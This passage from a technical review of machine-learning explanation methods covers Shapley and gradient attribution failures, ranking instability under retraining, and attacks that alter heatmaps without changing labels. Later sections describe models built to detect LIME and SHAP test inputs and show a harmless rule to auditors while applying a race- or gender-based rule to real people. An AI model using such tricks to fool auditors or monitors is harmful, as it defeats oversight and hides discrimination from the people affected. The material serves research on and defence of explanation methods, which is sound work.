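One of the paper's calculations uses simple models, such as f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is 1 and the reference data are half −0.8 and half 0.8. The score is then 0.36a − 1, while the slope at the input is 2a − 1. In about 31% of the models, a lies between 0.5 and about 2.8, so the score is negative even though the output rises with x at the input. The paper puts the error rate for families of this kind between 25% and 50%.

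Random curves are not trained networks either, so the experiments matter more. They covered five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs). For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and took 20 test inputs. The first task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output on average, and the second was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. The researchers found the correct answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction.

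SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, but they have limits. The SHAP scores were estimated from samples, so sampling may have caused some of the errors. The image tests examined single pixels, whereas people usually look at a heatmap to find an important region.

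The other reply is that a narrower question can have a reliable answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change to a feature, the gradient always distinguishes models that respond to the feature from models that barely do. Complete and linear methods can fail even here, because their scores also depend on how the model behaves at the baseline, which may be far from the input. For larger changes the gradient can fail too, but anyone with access to the model can run it on altered inputs and see how the output changes.

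### Irrelevant features with high scores

A score of zero is especially easy to misread. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results. The theorem covers only features that vary over a range, whereas a criterion is either applied or not, but the same inference can also fail with yes-or-no features.

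Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with only two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The output to explain is 1, at the input (1, 1). All four inputs are equally likely, so the features are independent and the marginal and conditional Shapley values agree. The average output is 0.75. Fixing x₁ at 1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and then fixing x₂ at 1 changes nothing. Fixing x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and then fixing x₁ lowers it to 1. Averaging each feature's changes over the two orders gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.25.

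Anyone using these scores to decide what to change would choose x₂. But changing x₂ alone has no effect, while changing x₁ raises the output to 1.5.

The arithmetic is correct and satisfies every condition of Shapley's theorem. A feature that never affects the output always scores zero, but x₂ affects the output when x₁ is 0, so its score need not be zero. A feature that does affect the output can still score zero if its effects cancel out, as they do for x₁.

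*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to define which features matter. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, x₁ is sufficient by itself, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is irrelevant.

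To find out how often Shapley values disagree with this definition, they checked all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. For 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on at least one input. That figure counts a function even if only one of its 16 inputs has the problem. Across all functions, the problem occurred on about 10% of individual inputs.

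Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model. However, Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features. Exact Shapley values ranked an irrelevant feature too high for 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half of the inputs in three datasets. The SHAP software, which estimates these values, put the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.5% of the 3,200 inputs.

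Later papers extended the counterexamples. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Critics had objected that the models in the counterexamples were not continuous. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) responds with a family of continuous models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. In these models, the relevant feature still scores zero and the irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

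How much the counterexamples count against Shapley values depends on what a score is supposed to mean. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading if it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. Someone who wants to know how each feature's value shifts the expected output has no reason to accept that definition. But readers who think a high score means the feature decided the case are using a similar definition, so the counterexamples are a problem for them.

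### Explanations with a guarantee

A minimal sufficient set is itself an explanation with a guarantee. For the two-feature model, it amounts to the rule "if x₁ = 1, the output is 1", which holds for every input. The heuristic scores of LIME and SHAP have no such guarantee.

A contrastive explanation gives a matching guarantee for changes. It is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the output while all the others stay fixed. In the example, this set is again x₁ alone.

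Létoffé and colleagues also turn the logic into scores by keeping Shapley's formula but redefining v(S) as 1 if the features in S are sufficient and 0 otherwise. This gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Under this definition, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The main obstacle is computing time. Efficient algorithms can find a minimal sufficient set for decision trees and several other types of model, but for complex models even checking whether a set is sufficient can take too long. The nuSHAP software avoids this problem by checking only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. The guarantee then covers only that sample, so an input outside it could break the rule.

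In tests on 11 datasets, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 49 seconds on average, roughly comparable to SHAP. The two tools often ranked features differently. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their average agreement on the top features ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers. Létoffé and colleagues describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris data. The comparison can't show which tool is more useful, because they define importance differently.

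A full guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. If two sensors always agree in practice, a rule may still have to mention both because the model would behave differently if they disagreed. So formal explanations remove uncertainty about what the model computes, but they can still depend on impossible inputs.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

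A formal guarantee applies to one fixed model, but developers retrain their models regularly. With correlated features, the new model can be just as accurate as the old one and rank the features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature first.
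- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that retraining might produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

"Complete" here has nothing to do with scores adding up. (The paper also summarises the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

No feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two equally good models rank features j and k in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature ahead of the other, say j ahead of k, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. But one of the models scores k higher, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

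The argument therefore depends on whether such pairs of models exist. The simplest case is the earlier example of two features that are always equal. The models x₁ and x₂ make identical predictions but have opposite marginal scores. More generally, if two features play symmetrical roles in the data, swapping them inside a trained model leaves its expected accuracy unchanged and swaps their scores. Unless the scores were equal, the original and swapped models rank the two features in opposite orders.

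Caraker and colleagues checked the core theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step. The theorem requires only that models with opposite feature rankings exist. The paper's numerical bounds rest on further assumptions, which it states as axioms.

One bound concerns boosted trees, a type of model that adds small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors that remain. Whichever of two correlated features the first tree splits on gets a head start, because it uses up most of the information they share. The axioms say that importance is proportional to the number of splits on a feature. They also say that, with T trees and a correlation of ρ, the leading feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and the other gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). Dividing the first by the second gives

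importance ratio = 1/(1 − ρ²),

which is about 5.3 at ρ = 0.9.

Lean can confirm that this ratio follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real boosted trees. In the paper's simulations at ρ = 0.9, the leading feature had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on tree depth. The formula predicts the correct direction but greatly overstates the size of the effect.

There is stronger evidence that rankings change in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of correlated features, more than 10% of the models ranked the two in the less common order. By this standard, 68% of the datasets were unstable. A single pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, so 68% is not the share of rankings that are unreliable. Datasets with more features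 also have more pairs, and 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 93% of the rest.

In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the attribution ranking flipped 48% of the time, close to chance. Some of the instability came from using different test data for each model. When the researchers kept the test data fixed, the number of unstable feature pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

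Correlation between features makes their ranking unstable only when they are also similar in importance. In loan data from Lending Club, a US lender, two features had a correlation of 0.86, but one mattered much more than the other, and the ranking of every correlated pair was stable.

In a simulation with several correlated kinds of income, 43% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason for the refusal depending on which of 25 models the lender used. This matters wherever the law requires lenders to give reasons.

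### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. It trains many models with different seeds, averages the size of each feature's SHAP values across them, and reports a tie when it cannot separate two features. In one test on synthetic data, flips fell below 1% with 25 models. In another, they fell to 3–4%, compared with 16–19% for single models.

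The method must be able to report ties. If one feature matters more on average, averaging over enough models will reveal it. But if two features matter equally, their averages will still differ slightly by chance, so a ranking without ties would order them at random, however many models were averaged.

Twenty-five models are not always enough, since the order of the two breast-cancer measurements flipped 30% of the time with that many. Caraker and colleagues report no flips with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so they apparently had no second set to compare them with. Their own formula gives about 120 as the number of models needed for this pair.

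DASH's average also describes the models that a training procedure tends to produce, whereas ordinary SHAP describes a single model. The average suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements predict a disease. But a bank that refused a loan used one particular model, and retraining would not change what that model did. When a specific model matters, as in finding a fault in a deployed system, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores beside the average, with a warning that the order of the correlated features is unstable.

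## Small changes to the input that rewrite the explanation

Retraining a model can reorder its explanation, and so can a change to the input that nobody would notice. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou published the first such attack in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They searched for pairs of images that look alike to a person and get the same label from the network but have very different explanations.

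The attack starts from a real image and changes it in 300 small steps. Each step shifts every pixel in the direction that changes the explanation most, but no pixel can move beyond a set limit, such as 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Among the versions that still have the original label, the attacker keeps the one whose explanation changed most. The attack can lower the scores of the top pixels, move the centre of the heatmap as far as possible, or concentrate the scores in a chosen region. In one example of concentrating the scores, the heatmap for a photograph of a trailer truck moved to a cloud above the truck.

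Ghorbani and colleagues tested 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, on the SqueezeNet network. They attacked gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside a network with its activity on a reference input. The attacks worked against all three, although integrated gradients were the hardest to change.

Random noise also had a large effect. After each pixel's value was raised or lowered by 8 at random, the original and noisy images shared fewer than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. That figure overstates the effect of the noise, because the overall shape of the heatmap hardly changed, whereas the attacks changed the shape as well.

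Influence functions, which explain an output by listing the training examples that affected it most, have the same weakness. On a network that tells roses from sunflowers, an attack replaced three of the top five examples on average. In one case, the network became more confident in its correct label of "sunflower", while the top examples changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

### Choosing the false explanation

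Two years later, an attacker could also decide what the false explanation would show. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

Here t is the heatmap the attacker wants. The first term measures how far the explanation is from t, and the second measures how much the model's output has changed. γ sets the balance between them.

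The search relies on measuring how the explanation changes as each pixel changes. In a network of ReLU units, the gradient is constant over small regions and then jumps, so its rate of change is zero almost everywhere and cannot guide the search. Both research teams therefore replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the search. They then tested the finished image on the original network.

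Dombrowski and colleagues attacked six explanation methods on VGG-16, a widely used image network, with 100 ImageNet images for each method:

- the gradient
- the gradient multiplied by the input
- integrated gradients
- guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and pattern attribution, which pass scores backwards through the network under modified rules.

For all six, the new heatmaps closely resembled their targets. Every image kept its label, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001. In one demonstration, the heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The attack produced similar results on three other networks.

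### Why the explanation moves when the output does not

The function f(a, b) = max(a, b), which returns the larger of two features, shows the cause. At (1.00, 0.99), the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gets all the credit. If a falls by 0.01 and b rises by 0.01, the output is still 1.00, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and b gets all the credit.

The inputs that give an output of exactly 1.00 form two straight lines that meet at a corner at (1, 1). The gradient is always perpendicular to these lines, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. A ReLU network can compute this function exactly, as b + ReLU(a − b), and large image networks have a vast number of these corners. An attacker only has to move the image around one of these corners, along the surface where the output stays the same.

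Mathematicians call the sharpness of such a bend its curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit for networks of softplus units, softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)), where a larger β gives a sharper bend:

change in explanation ≤ βC × distance along the surface of equal output.

The explanation in this formula is the gradient, rescaled to a length of 1, and C depends on the network's weights. For the smoothed version of max(a, b), C is about 0.71. With β = 1, the rescaled gradient can therefore change by at most about 0.01 between the two points above. With β = 1,000, the limit is at least 10, which adds no restriction because two rescaled gradients can never differ by more than 2. A true ReLU corresponds to an infinite β.

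The distance in the formula can also be much longer than the straight line between two images, because it is measured along the surface. If the surface folds back on itself, two nearly identical images may be far apart along it, and the theorem then permits a large change in the explanation.

The attack is easier on images with more pixels. As a simplified case, suppose a network responds to a weighted sum of d inputs, with weights of equal size whose squares add up to 1. Moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by ε√d. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as one of 32 × 32, so the same small change to each input moves the sum seven times as far. Ghorbani and colleagues found the small images in CIFAR-10 harder to attack than those in ImageNet.

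They also point out that the explanation method has not malfunctioned. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity differs between them. In the example, a is the only feature that matters for tiny changes at (1.00, 0.99). The reader's mistake is to treat that as the reason images like this one get their label. A defence therefore needs to change something other than how accurately the gradient is calculated.

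### Smoothing, and what a smoothed explanation describes

The bound suggests a simple defence, which is to keep the model but compute its explanation from a copy with softplus units and a small β. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well in practice. The table shows the effect on max(a, b).

| Version of the function | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Output at both points |
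| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 1.06 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.69 |

Lowering β on manipulated photographs brought back heatmaps close to the originals. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this, the heatmaps were less like the target than before, but the manipulation still partly worked.

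SmoothGrad has a similar effect. For a network with a single layer, its average converges to the softplus result as the number of noisy copies grows. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature would give average gradients of about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged, but it needs one calculation for each copy, typically 10 to 50, while softplus smoothing needs only one. It also adds randomness, so with 50 copies, the score for a in the example would typically differ from its long-run average by about 0.07.

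A smoothed explanation describes a smoothed model, not the one making the decisions. In the last row of the table, the smoothed function returns 1.69 where the model returns 1.00. The smoothed function's gradient gives b half the credit at (1.00, 0.99), although slightly increasing b there doesn't change the model's output.

Smoothing can be defended because the unsmoothed gradient is accurate only for very small changes. If b rises by 0.10 instead, the output rises by 0.09, and an explanation that gives b no credit would have been a poor guide. Choosing β is therefore much like choosing the neighbourhood width in LIME. It sets how large a change the explanation covers, so a supplier who smooths should report the β used. The choice hardly matters far from any corner. At (4, 0), the gradient with β = 1 is (0.98, 0.02), close to the model's own (1, 0).

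### Training a smoother model

The mismatch disappears if the deployed model is itself smooth. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) makes β a learned parameter and penalises large values of it during training. It also limits how much each layer can magnify its input, because this magnification can multiply the curvature of the surrounding layers. The paper measures curvature as the rate at which the gradient changes, divided by the size of the gradient.

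The table gives their results for ResNet-18, another common image network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training method | Accuracy | Average curvature | Seconds per epoch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 77.4% | 271 | 100 |
| Softplus units and weight decay | 77.4% | 70 | 100 |
| Curvature penalty | 77.3% | 70 | 160 |
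| Curvature and gradient penalties | 77.3% | 25 | 350 |
| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 64 | 500 |

Multiplying the curvature by the size of a small change to the input gives a rough limit on how much the gradient can change, relative to its length. For an input change of length 0.01, the limit is about 270% for the standard model and 25% for the model with both penalties. In tests with random noise, the gradients of low-curvature models were about ten times as stable as those of standard models.

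The method in the second row, proposed earlier by Dombrowski and colleagues, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It uses softplus units and weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights. It lowered curvature as much as the new penalty did, without taking more time or reducing accuracy. Only the combination with a gradient penalty did clearly better, but it made training 3.5 times slower.

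Srinivas and colleagues tested the stability of gradients with random noise, not with attacks designed to change an explanation, which are harder to withstand. Their method also leaves out self-attention layers, the main component of transformers, so it does not cover many current models. Training penalties also don't help an auditor who has to explain a model already in use.

Adversarial training, the last row, means training a model on inputs that an attacker has altered to cause wrong answers. It can also change what the explanations look like. Bagheri Shouraki (2025) compared heatmaps from networks that detect bone fractures with regions marked by an orthopaedic surgeon, and found that heatmaps from the more robust networks matched those regions more closely. This is evidence that the explanations are more plausible. A robust network may also rely more on the fracture, but the closer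 match doesn't establish that its explanations are more faithful.

The heatmaps also depend on how the network was trained. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained against attacks of different strengths produced very different heatmaps for the same image, as did networks that differed only in their random seed.

### Averaging several methods, and certified limits

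Another defence is to run several explanation methods and average their scores. Baniecki and Biecek describe a version by Rieger and Hansen in which an attacker changed the guided-backpropagation heatmap of an image, but the average of three other methods stayed close to the original. Running several methods takes longer than running one.

The protection from averaging explanations depends on the attacker targeting only one of them. An average of gradient-based explanations also has a rate of change, so an attacker can use it in Dombrowski's formula in place of a single explanation. Baniecki and Biecek also note that an attack on one gradient-based method can fool others. An average is also harder to interpret than its parts. In the small model from earlier, averaging the gradient and the Shapley value for input a would give 2.75, which is neither the effect of a small change nor a share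 of the output.

A stronger defence is a certificate, a proof that no change up to a stated size can move the explanation beyond a stated limit. Suppose each feature of max(a, b) can change by up to 0.02. Around (3, 1), the gradient is always (1, 0), so a certificate for the original model can be exact. Around (1.00, 0.99), the score for a can be 0 or 1, so a certificate can't rule out either value. Smoothing with β = 1 keeps the score for a between 0.49 and 0.52 there, but that guarantee applies to the smoothed function, not the original model.

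For a real network, the proof has to track the range of possible values through every layer. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the limits are loose for deep networks unless training keeps the ranges narrow. A certified method by Wicker and colleagues, included in Baniecki and Biecek's survey, covers tabular data and small images. It also handles small changes to the model's weights, which most of the other defences here do not address.

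A certificate guarantees only that an explanation is stable. A method that gave every pixel the same score for every image would pass perfectly while explaining nothing. It would also do well in any evaluation that measures only how little the heatmap moves, so researchers need to test defences for faithfulness as well as stability.

### Attacks that need less access

The 2017 and 2019 attacks use the network's internal parameters, which the person submitting an image rarely has. AttaXAI, which Tamam and colleagues published in 2023, does not need them. According to Baniecki and Biecek, it uses a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to an image, keeps the most successful versions and changes those again. This process takes many attempts.

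Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, replaced the search with a single step that uses only the model's predictions and explanations. To attack a picture of a dog, for example:

1. Find the model's second choice of label, such as "cat".
2. From a collection of cat pictures, take the one that the model is most confident about.
3. Get the explanation for the cat picture, and select the pixels with the highest positive scores.
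4. Blend those pixels faintly into the same positions in the dog picture.

The attacker therefore also needs pictures from the second class. Pesce and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B16. They measured the total change in the pixel scores as a percentage of the original total, and compared it with the change caused by random noise. On this scale, two heatmaps with equal totals and no overlap would differ by 200%.

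The results below are for one setting, in which the attacker selected 10% of the positive-scoring pixels and gave the cat picture a weight of 6% in the blend.

| Network and explanation method | Change from the attack | Change from random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, gradient | 61% | 52% |
| ResNet-18, DeepLIFT SHAP | 53% | 50% |
| ViT-B16, gradient | 75% | 41% |
| ViT-B16, DeepLIFT SHAP | 109% | 56% |

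DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT results over several reference inputs. In all four cases, the model's confidence in its original label changed by less than 3 percentage points on average.

The attack clearly beats random noise on the vision transformer. On ResNet-18 it adds little, and with DeepLIFT SHAP, random noise did more damage than the attack whenever the attacker used 5% of the pixels or fewer. The attacked images differed slightly more from the originals than the noisy ones did, which gives the attack an advantage in the comparison. The attacker also can't choose what the new heatmap shows. The attack is therefore much weaker than Dombrowski's, although it is much easier to carry out.

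### Models that match pictures with text

Vision-language models handle images and text together. The best known, CLIP, turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how well they match. Its explanations often come from repeating this comparison for each patch of the picture, so a heatmap for "bench" shows which patches best match that word.

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attack these heatmaps with X-Shift, which alters the picture so that selected patches match a different word, such as "ground", while the picture as a whole still matches "bench". The attacker needs the model's gradients, and can compute them for CLIP because its parameters are public.

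Three versions of CLIP were tested on three collections of photographs. The overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack was calculated by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either, so 1 means no change.

| Photographs | Overlap after the attack | Approximate share of top patches that stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71% |
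| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76% |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93% |

Babadi and Karimipour conclude that an attacker can manipulate these explanations arbitrarily. The table doesn't support that, since most of the top patches stayed in place even on ImageNet, and nearly all did on Flickr30k.

Another experiment in the paper weakens the case. It removed the part of the attack that targets the explanation and kept only the parts meant to hold the label steady and separate the patches. The heatmap's top patches then moved more than they did under the full attack, with an overlap of 0.72 compared with 0.79, but the paper's text wrongly describes this as a minimal shift.

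The evidence that the labels held is also weaker than it looks. X-Shift changed no label probability by more than 0.004 on average, but in the paper's comparison with ordinary adversarial attacks, labels changed alongside probability shifts of only 0.001 to 0.006. X-Shift did preserve the label in both cases in that comparison. It is reasonable to conclude that CLIP's heatmaps are vulnerable, but not that an attacker has the same control over them as Dombrowski and colleagues had over VGG-16's.

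### Attacks and ordinary noise in medical images

Hospital images vary even without an attacker, because scanner settings differ and software compresses files. *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition* (Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) compared this ordinary variation with deliberate attacks. The study used eight networks, ten explanation methods and three datasets (skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays). The attack could change each pixel's value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the researchers ran it on 100 images for each method.

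The table shows some of the results for skin lesions with the ResNet-50 network. Similarity is a standard image-comparison score, used here to measure how alike the heatmaps look before and after the change, where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM++ is a refinement of Grad-CAM.

| Change to the image | Model accuracy | Similarity, Grad-CAM++ | Similarity, SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | 91% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
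| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Lower contrast is the fairest test of ordinary noise because it left accuracy almost unchanged. Compression and speckle caused more wrong predictions, and an explanation should change when the prediction does. Grad-CAM++ explanations stayed largely the same with lower contrast but not under attack. Plain gradient explanations changed a lot in both cases, with a similarity of 0.29 under attack and 0.36 with lower contrast.

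Repetto and colleagues rate SmoothGrad the most robust method for convolutional networks, the older type of image network. The similarity between its explanations before and after an attack ranged from 0.62 to 0.93 across networks and datasets, while the plain gradient never exceeded 0.45. This supports the theory that smoothing helps.

But SmoothGrad's scores in the table are almost the same for four very different disturbances. Some of the difference between its heatmaps before and after a disturbance may come from the random noise SmoothGrad adds, which would also make two heatmaps of the same untouched image differ. Running it twice on each original image would show how much the noise contributes. If the effect is large, SmoothGrad is more resistant to attack than it appears from these scores, but less repeatable.

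The results also depend on the measure used. Repetto and colleagues introduced a second score that averages each pixel with its neighbours before comparing heatmaps, so that a small shift in the highlighted area counts for less. On this score, the plain gradient's heatmaps for ResNet-50 reached 0.75 under attack, compared with 0.29 on the first score. A doctor looking for the highlighted part of a lesion may therefore notice less change than one would expect from the pixel scores. The chest X-ray results need more caution, since their scores varied so much that *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) left that dataset out.

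For vision transformers, AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to self-attention, resisted attacks best. On skin lesions, the similarity between its explanations before and after the image was changed was 0.71 to 0.95 under attack, but only 0.45 to 0.72 with speckle noise. A method can therefore withstand a skilled attacker who is limited to small changes and still give a different explanation when the scanner is noisy. The noise altered the images far more than the attack did, so these results don't show which is more dangerous for changes of the same size.

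## Models that behave differently on the explainer's test points

Someone who controls the model can mislead an explainer without altering any input. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, and a company can build a model that detects these inputs. The model applies a biased rule to real people and a harmless one to the explainer's test points. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this to the Dieselgate scandal, in which car software detected when an emissions test was running and reduced emissions only during the test.

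Slack and colleagues built their gender-based loan model this way. Their recipe combines two rules:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise.

Here f is the biased rule and ψ is the harmless one, which uses a decoy feature unrelated to race or gender. To choose between them, the model uses a detector that Slack and colleagues trained on both real records and artificial ones made the same way as the explainer's.

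### Why the explanation describes the harmless rule

For tables of numbers, LIME makes its altered copies by adding random noise to the features. A count of previous arrests might become 2.4, and the new values may be inconsistent with each other. If the detector recognises these copies, the model uses ψ for all of them, so LIME fits its line to the harmless rule. LIME's measure of fit can't reveal the problem, because LIME calculates it on the same copies.

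SHAP is harder to manipulate because it mixes a person's values with those of a reference record, and its scores must add up to the real output. Suppose a model takes race, age and a decoy feature as inputs. The person whose output is being explained has race = 1 and decoy = 1, the reference record has 0 for both, and their ages differ. The biased rule returns race, the harmless rule returns the decoy, and the detector correctly identifies every mixture of the two records.

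The output is 0 for the reference record and 1 for the person. Whatever order the features join in, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the decoy joins. The decoy therefore gets a Shapley value of 1, and race gets 0.

If the person's decoy is also 0, every mixture returns 0, and the output reaches 1 only when race and age are both included. SHAP has to divide the total of 1 among the features, so race and age each get ½, even though age has no effect on any decision. The attack weakens the evidence that the model uses race but doesn't remove it.

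### Results on three datasets

Slack and colleagues tested the attack on three public datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their predicted risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. The biased rule used only race for COMPAS, only the white share of the population for Communities and Crime, and only gender for German Credit.

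The decoys for the first two datasets were invented columns of random zeros and ones. For German Credit, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income. The researchers built each model on 90% of the records and explained its decisions on the other 10%. The table shows how often the attack moved the sensitive feature out of first place.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys |
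| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested |

For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and gave every other feature about 0. After the attack, race had a coefficient of 0 and the decoy had 0.42.

With two decoys, the harmless rule returned 1 when exactly one of them was 1. LIME ranked the decoys first and second for nearly everyone. SHAP did better than it had with one decoy, which Slack and colleagues attribute to its requirement that scores add up. When no single feature explains the output, SHAP spreads the credit across more features, including race.

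### What the attack costs, and when it fails

The models built to fool LIME made the same prediction as the biased rule on every real test record. The models built to fool SHAP did so for 91% of COMPAS defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities.

A random decoy agrees with the biased rule half the time by chance, so 75% agreement means that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities as artificial and the model gave them random predictions. The equivalent share for COMPAS is about 18%.

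Such losses are not inevitable. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) repeated the SHAP attack in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* and got at least 97% agreement on Communities and Crime, but only 83% on German Credit.

The attack fails if the detector can't tell real inputs from artificial ones. Slack and colleagues tested the attack on COMPAS with detectors of varying accuracy, measured by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses artificial inputs or flags real ones. Against LIME, the attack mostly failed until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then succeeded almost completely. SHAP's explanations began to get less accurate at about 0.45, but hiding race entirely took a very accurate detector.

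Changing the explainer's settings gave no protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well when the neighbourhood width was set anywhere from a fifth of the default to somewhat above it. The researchers built the attack on SHAP for a reference set of 10 typical records, but it worked just as well with 5 or 15. Switching to a different explainer helped, since models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, and those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

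The experiments show that LIME and SHAP can miss even the most extreme bias. An auditor could easily catch these particular models by comparing their decisions for each group, because their decisions on real people depend on race or gender alone. A more realistic attacker would make the bias milder and use the false explanation to give an innocent reason for the gap between groups.

### Counterfactual explanations

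A related attack makes a model look fair when an auditor asks what people would have to change to get a better decision. Many counterfactual methods start from a person's record and change it step by step until the model would accept it. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks trained on the Communities and Crime dataset so that this search covered similar distances for two groups. The training also made the search much shorter when a small, fixed change was added to the input.

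With one standard search method, the average distance was 35.7 for the disadvantaged group and 35.3 for the favoured group. Adding the secret change to the favoured group's records cut their distance to 1.8, a 20-fold reduction. With three other methods, the reduction was 2.3-fold to 4.5-fold. An auditor who didn't know about the change would see roughly equal treatment, while the company could offer the favoured group a far easier route to a good decision. The networks' accuracy stayed within 1% of ordinary networks' accuracy.

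### Making the test points realistic

The attack on LIME and SHAP depends on the explainers' artificial inputs looking different from real data, so the most direct defence is to make those inputs more realistic. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja replaced the usual sampling with data generators, models trained to produce records resembling the training data. They called the resulting methods gLIME and gSHAP.

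The experiment was unusually demanding because the attacker had the same generators as the defender and could train a detector on the kind of test points the defender would use. The best generator, built from random decision trees, made gLIME much harder to fool than LIME on COMPAS and German Credit. It also worked best for gSHAP, though gSHAP remained easier to fool than gLIME.

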